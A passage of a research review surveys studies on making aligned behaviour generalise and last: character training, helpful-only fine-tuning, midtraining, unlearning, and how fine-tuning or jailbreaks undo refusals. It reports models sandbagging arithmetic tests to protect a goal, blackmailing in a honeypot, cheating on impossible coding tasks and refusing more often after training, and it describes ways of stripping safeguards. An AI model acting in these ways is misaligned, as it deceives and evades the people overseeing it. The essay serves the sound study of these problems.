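The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Topics included deception, health advice and cheating on programming tasks.

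The researchers then used the same conversations but rewarded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant gain on ten representative tests, whereas the original reward had improved results on seven of them. Neither the conversations alone nor the amount of training explains that improvement, which leaves the reward. The original reward differed in what it favoured, but it was also more detailed, and more detailed feedback may help a model regardless of which behaviour it favours.

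A further run used new conversations only about health, to test whether the effects of training would spread to other domains. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose by 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. The effects of training on good behaviour in one domain can therefore spread to others, much as the effects of training on bad medical advice do.

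Greater caution explains part of the improvement. The model trained in all twelve domains refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and in everyday chats its refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On questions both models answered, the twelve-domain model still did better in 19 of 20 tests.

The trained model also resisted adversarial prompts better than the comparison model. When a prompt told the models to play a careless medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt describing a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not just made the model ignore instructions. Health was one of the training domains, though, so this is weaker evidence of broad effects than the programming result.

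The researchers also fine-tuned both kinds of model on bad medical advice. Alignment scores on a general test fell by 0.36 in the untreated model and by only 0.08 in the one trained on beneficial traits. In this experiment the untreated model had received no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long run of it might have given the same protection.

### One response or a whole character

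If a persona affects many behaviours at once, training a character should generalise better than training a single response. Researchers can test this with helpful-only models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. They already use these models to measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide in an ordinary model.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) first tried simple anti-refusal training on Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. This training combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on harmful requests with compliant answers, plus some mathematics. The models complied, but they also gave some misaligned answers to innocent questions and tended to endorse users' delusions. When users asked about a harmful answer, the models often said they regretted it. They also kept complying when a system prompt told them to refuse, so they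 had not simply learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data caused no such misalignment, which points to the anti-refusal examples as the cause.

All the training examples were in English, but the models also complied with harmful requests in Chinese. The behaviour generalised across languages even though the models did not take on a consistent character.

The researchers then wrote a constitution for an assistant that helps with everything and sees good reasons for doing so. They added conversations about this constitution to the training and, in one version, synthetic documents based on it. The resulting models were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were more willing to refuse when a system prompt asked them to, but they still endorsed delusions. The version trained on documents also deliberately underperformed on arithmetic tests more often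 than the others, to protect a goal it had been given or had imagined.

This comparison favours character training but does not isolate its effect. The character-trained models received extra data, some of which taught behaviours that the tests measured, such as obeying an instruction to refuse. According to the study, these behaviours did not follow automatically from a general description of the character.

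A helpful-only model doesn't always become generally misaligned without character training. Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only GPT-4o and found that it misbehaved in a few narrow areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was not generally misaligned. OpenAI had never trained that model to refuse, so perhaps it had no habit of refusing to overcome. That can't be the full explanation, because in the helpful-only study, anti-refusal training often caused more misalignment when it started from a base model than from a safety-trained one.

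The character training in that study builds on a method from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers describe a character in about ten first-person statements and have a teacher model answer prompts in that character. They then use DPO to train a student model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Finally, the student writes reflections on its character and holds conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on 12,000 of these texts.

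The experiments covered eleven characters, from sarcastic to deeply caring, in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the models were told to drop any role and answer naturally, characters instilled by training persisted better than those set by a system prompt, and on average better than those produced by steering. In another test, the original model answered a question and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier then predicted the character from the continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score was 0.79 when training stopped after DPO and 0.95 when it also included the reflections. The gain was similar in the other two models.

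Adding the reflections also increased the amount of training, and Maiya and colleagues did not compare them with an equal amount of other text in character. The measure is also limited, because a classifier can recognise a sarcastic or poetic assistant from its tone. A high score therefore shows that the assistant's manner is stable, but it is weak evidence of what the assistant would do with a chance to cheat.

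The character a model adopts can itself depend on a surface cue. In one of Anthropic's honeypots, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good conduct seems to have been tied to the Claude character, which it did not always adopt.

### The stage of training

Safety training builds on tendencies a model already has. The helpful-only study found that some base models refused many harmful requests after being fine-tuned only on harmless mathematics. That tendency must have come from pretraining, so developers might be able to make good behaviour broader by shaping what a model expects of AI systems before they train it as an assistant.

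OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and the final stages of training. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs faced a temptation and behaved well. A second copy was trained on documents in which the AIs behaved badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

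On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one that had read about good AIs on top. The difference mostly disappeared in chat tests, where both copies that had read documents did at least as well as the copy that had read none. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the stories ended. In agent tests, such as impossible coding tasks and opportunities to break rules secretly, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected the chat and agent scores more than the documents did.

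Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got a much better result from documents. They trained a base model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on a small set of ordinary chats. The model's rate of blackmail in a honeypot test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

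Two differences between the experiments seem to me more important than the others in explaining the disagreement. Anthropic's documents described the particular character that the model would later play, while OpenAI's described a variety of fictional AIs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which could have reinforced what the documents taught, whereas OpenAI left out safety training to measure the documents' effect alone. The amount of text is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since OpenAI used hundreds of millions of tokens. The reasons given in Anthropic's documents can't be the whole explanation either, because OpenAI's documents also described why the AI had rejected the alternative.

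OpenAI's design isolates the effect of the documents' content, because its copies differed only in that. Neither company isolated the effect of the training stage, which would require giving a model the same documents earlier or later in its training. Anthropic came closest when it rewrote its documents as chats. The documents taught the model more facts about the constitution than the chats did, but the model answered open-ended questions about its values almost equally well after training on either format.

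## What unlearning and retraining show about what remains

Training can improve a model's behaviour in many situations without removing its ability to behave the old way. Suppose a company trains a model to stop writing insults, and a customer then fine-tunes it on a few hundred polite sales emails. If the insults come back, the emails can't have taught them, so the company's training must have only suppressed the model's ability to write them. Researchers use retraining like this mostly to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove a piece of knowledge or an ability.

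### Why relearning speed needs a comparison

The inference is harder when the retraining data contains what the model should have forgotten, because the model may be learning it again. Suppose a model solves 90% of multiplication problems, and unlearning lowers this to 5%. After retraining on 200 problems, it solves 80%. A second model that never learned multiplication also starts at 5%, but reaches only 20% after training on the same 200 problems. Learning from the new examples accounts for about 15 points of the first model's 75-point gain, and the other 60 must come from something it had kept. If the second model had also reached 80%, the first model's quick recovery would show only that multiplication is easy to learn.

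Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other. The same happened when they used multiplication and division in place of Korean. Models with almost the same outputs can therefore differ in what they have kept, so testing outputs alone cannot show that unlearning has removed anything.

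### Recovering facts from other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to rule out new learning. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but if it had dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact would have the same weights, apart from chance differences in training. In symbols,

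$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights before unlearning, $U$ is the unlearning method, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much information remains in a large model after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They divided facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated historical events, into five groups of 157. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. Retraining on the four groups could not teach the model the facts in the fifth, but it could undo a general suppression of such facts.

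Unlearning left most of the information from pretraining in the model. After retraining, the model reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The questions had four options, so guessing inflates the figure a little. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is about 83% of the original's margin over chance.

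The result was different for knowledge that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. They taught the model random birthdays for invented people, then made it unlearn them. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, alignment behaviours, which developers mostly add by fine-tuning, might also be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. But the experiment used only one dataset, and the third method left most of the information recoverable.

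The test can show that information remains, but not that it is gone. Each fact might be hidden in a different way, in which case recovering some would not expose the rest. The test also doesn't work for general skills such as programming, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

### Unlearning that depends on sentence form

Unlearning can itself be a shallow mapping. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then retrained it on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could again give the forgotten authors' full names. The first set asked about the same ten authors but not for their names, for example where each was born. The second asked for the names of other authors, in nearly the same words as the unlearned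 questions.

With all three unlearning methods, retraining on questions about other authors restored forgotten names more often than retraining on the same authors. With one method, after 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on the same authors recovered nothing, but a few updates on similarly worded questions about other people restored forgotten names. A model is very unlikely to guess a full name like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", so the retraining must have uncovered something that was still in the weights.

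Yoon and colleagues explain this by comparing two parts of each answer. Unlearning had made the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" much less likely, but had less effect on the name that follows it. Retraining on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the name returned with it. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the unlearning had to suppress the names themselves. After 50 or more steps of this unlearning, retraining did not bring the names back, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

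They also report that safety training methods such as DPO, when used for unlearning, are far more vulnerable to this kind of retraining than methods designed for unlearning. Safety training teaches the model to decline the question, so it may leave the model's knowledge of the answer almost unchanged.

### Measuring what is left inside the model

Retraining a model to test what knowledge remains also changes the model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) test for remaining knowledge without any training in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They give the original model a question and its answer, then replace the model's activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model. If the unlearned model's activations still carry the fact, the original model can use it and will still assign the answer a high probability.

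To interpret the result, the researchers repeat the procedure with a model that never saw the fact. At layer $l$, let $d_l$ be the fall in the answer's log-probability with activations from the model that never saw it, and $u_l$ the fall with activations from the unlearned model. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_l d_l\, r_l}{\sum_l d_l}, \qquad r_l = \frac{u_l}{d_l} \text{ (limited to between 0 and 1)}$$

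and the sum includes only layers where $d_l$ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 that it is as absent as in a model that never saw it. Suppose the fact matters at two layers, where $d_l$ is 2.0 and 1.0, and $u_l$ is 0.5 and 0.8. The score is 1.3 divided by 3.0, or about 0.43, so more than half of the fact's trace remains.

In tests on small Llama models, this score separated models that had learned a set of facts from models that had not with an AUROC of 0.971, better than 19 other measures. It also detected knowledge that output tests had missed. But the original model reads the fact, so a low score does not prove that the unlearned model could still use the fact by itself. The method also needs a model trained without the facts, which developers rarely have for a large commercial system.

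### Distillation and data filtering

If traces of an ability survive in a model's weights after unlearning, one remedy is to train a new model on its outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues first made a model unlearn an ability, then distilled it by training a randomly initialised student to reproduce its outputs. The student acquired the behaviour the unlearned model still showed, but little of the ability that remained in its weights. It relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some tests almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

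Training a new student is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging a copy of the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the damage. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weight. More damage made the removal more lasting but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method matched training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing.

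The method did less well on a more realistic test, in which the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Google's Gemma 2 2B. It made relearning harder, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled the model on too little text.

Developers can also keep the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents that might contain a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training, without measurable harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas safeguards added after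 pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The researchers also fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, but did not bring back the knowledge in the filtered models.

Filtering seems to work much less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. A model that has never read a particular insult can still put it together from ordinary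 words. Refusal, honesty and the other alignment behaviours are also tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge, so we can learn little about how to make them last from the success of filtering.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Several of these results fit an older account of fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, to a model's existing abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves.

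They studied small models on artificial tasks, where they knew exactly what each model could do. In one task, a model could already count the a's in a string, and fine-tuning taught it to count the b's. Every string in the fine-tuning data had the same surplus of b's over a's, say three, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding three. Removing a few weights or neurons from models like this often restored the original ability, and a simple probe could still read the old answers from the activations. Further fine-tuning on some of the pretraining data revived the old ability within a few steps. The researchers also found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

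Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task. Their experiments make this plausible for large models but don't establish it. In the counting task, they deliberately designed the data so that the model could easily reuse its old ability. A model learning to refuse has no shortcut that easy, although the toxic vectors that survive DPO in GPT-2 show that safety training can leave an old ability in place.

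### Reading refused answers from activations

If refusal is a wrapper, the answer a model declines to give may still be present in its activations. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) looked for such answers in three chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose questions the models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given country or occupation, and used jailbreaks to get numerical answers. They then recorded the models' activations on a harmless sentence, such as "This document describes" followed by the country's name. A linear probe learned to predict the jailbroken answer from those activations.

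For a country's average IQ, the correlation between predicted and actual answers exceeded 0.8 in every model. For occupations, correlations were mostly around 0.7 in the largest model and lower in the two smaller ones. Probes trained on base models sometimes also worked on the chat versions, though often poorly for political figures and invented names. Where they worked, refusal training apparently left the relevant representations mostly unchanged.

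Calling these answers "knowledge" overstates the finding, because many of the questions have no reliable answer and the researchers measured only what the models would say. The probes may not have found stored answers either. A model that represents how rich a country is could use that to produce a stereotyped IQ estimate when jailbroken, and a probe could learn to do the same. Shrivastava and Holtzman also found that probes usually predicted answers better from activations on the jailbreak prompt itself, which suggests that the models generated some answers while responding instead of retrieving stored ones.

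They also tested whether the models use this information. When the models had to say which of two occupations ranked higher, their choices agreed well with the probe's predictions in some cases. But the models usually refused these comparisons too, and answered only under a jailbreak. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the hidden estimates affect ordinary advice, such as which degree a model suggests to a cleaner.

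### How fine-tuning weakens refusal

O'Brien and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues as evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safeguards. A firm that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing, unless it tests them again.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to push them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, with more capacity going to the larger datasets. A small disturbance then changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

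$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the model's fit to them. Ji and colleagues compare this relation to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment used 100 million, fine-tuning would change the model's fit to the alignment data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

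I would not take that ratio literally. The proof assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, but developers do alignment last. A carefully chosen example may also affect behaviour far more than an average sentence from the web. The experiments support a looser version of the claim. As fine-tuning went on, the models' performance fell quickly until they approached their pretraining behaviour, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

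Elasticity would also make bad fine-tuning easy to reverse, which fits the quick reversal of emergent misalignment. But the amount of data can't be the only influence on how much alignment a model keeps. When OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, a model with earlier training in beneficial traits lost much less of its alignment than one without it.

### Losing and recovering honesty about ignorance

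Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know something. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a set of factual questions. Afterwards, the model more often invented answers to questions that have none. About 60 steps of training on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of its honesty.

A probe trained on the model's activations before the fine-tuning to separate answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well afterwards, which suggests that the model had never stopped recognising the unanswerable ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damaged the model's expression of its ignorance but not its awareness of it. They then repaired the model without retraining it, by returning selected neurons to their earlier values with some adjustment.

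The speed of the recovery is weaker evidence than the probe. Shi and colleagues do not compare it with that of a model that had never learned to admit ignorance, which might also learn to do so within 60 steps. It is also unclear from their F1 scores what the retrained model had recovered. F1 rewards a model for declining unanswerable questions, but a model that declined everything would still score 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The refusal gap, how much more often the model declines unanswerable questions than answerable ones, is a better measure of what it recovered.

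| Test | Measure | After fine-tuning | After retraining | After neuron repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | F1 | 56.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| FalseQA | Refusal gap | 23.3 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| Non-existent concepts | F1 | 35.5 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| Non-existent concepts | Refusal gap | 13.8 | 8.9 | 35.8 |
| Known and unknown questions | F1 | 68.5 | 80.4 | 82.9 |
| Known and unknown questions | Refusal gap | 50.1 | 53.8 | 62.0 |

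On the first two tests, retraining raised F1 but narrowed the refusal gap, so its main effect was to make the model more likely to decline both kinds of question. The neuron repair did better on two of the three tests. The probe results still suggest that the model kept the relevant information, but a quick rise in F1 is not enough to show that its honesty had returned.

### Toxicity avoidance and sycophancy

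The evidence on toxicity avoidance is less direct. Relearning tests need a comparison with a similar model that never had the ability, and neither the edit that restored GPT-2's toxic text nor the fine-tuning that undid safety training across languages included one. Such a model would be hard to find because pretrained models can already write abuse. It would be easier to test toxicity avoidance itself. A researcher could train a model to avoid toxicity, weaken that behaviour by fine-tuning, and then measure whether the model relearns it faster than a base model learns it for the first time.

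The same design would work for sycophancy. To learn whether training against it had a lasting effect, researchers would have to undo that training and measure how quickly retraining restores the behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data would also be a useful test, since training models to be warmer has already made them more sycophantic.

### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

A behaviour that fine-tuning easily removes is not necessarily a shallow mapping, because retraining changes the weights and not the input.

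In Jain and colleagues' account, a thin wrapper can generalise well. A wrapper that finds the number of b's by counting the a's and adding three fails when a string has a different surplus of b's. But suppose a model learns to continue film reviews with the same sentiment by adding a small wrapper to an existing ability to recognise sentiment. It could handle reviews of every kind, including ones that call a film "not bad", and a few steps of training might still remove the wrapper. Refusal could also generalise well and be this easy to remove.

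Experiments on knowledge show that each of the two kinds of failure can occur without the other. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) sometimes pushed unlearning so far that a model's performance collapsed on everything. In many of these cases, brief retraining could bring back the lost knowledge but jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt could not, so testing with prompts alone would have missed what remained.

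O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had the opposite weakness. Long retraining did not restore the missing knowledge, but the models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the models' tendency to use it when a prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using such passages, but ordinary fine-tuning could undo it. None of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

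Which weakness matters more depends on who can change the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a refusal that disappears after fine-tuning on 100 examples offers little protection, no matter how many languages it works in. If a company lets users send prompts but not fine-tune, the greater danger is a refusal that fails when a request is rephrased in the past tense.

Instability across prompts and ease of removal can still have the same cause. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, unlearning was easy to reverse because it had targeted one form of sentence, and varying the sentences made the unlearning last longer. Varied training might also make refusal more stable across prompts and harder to remove, but recovery training did not protect Llama 2 from harmful fine-tuning.
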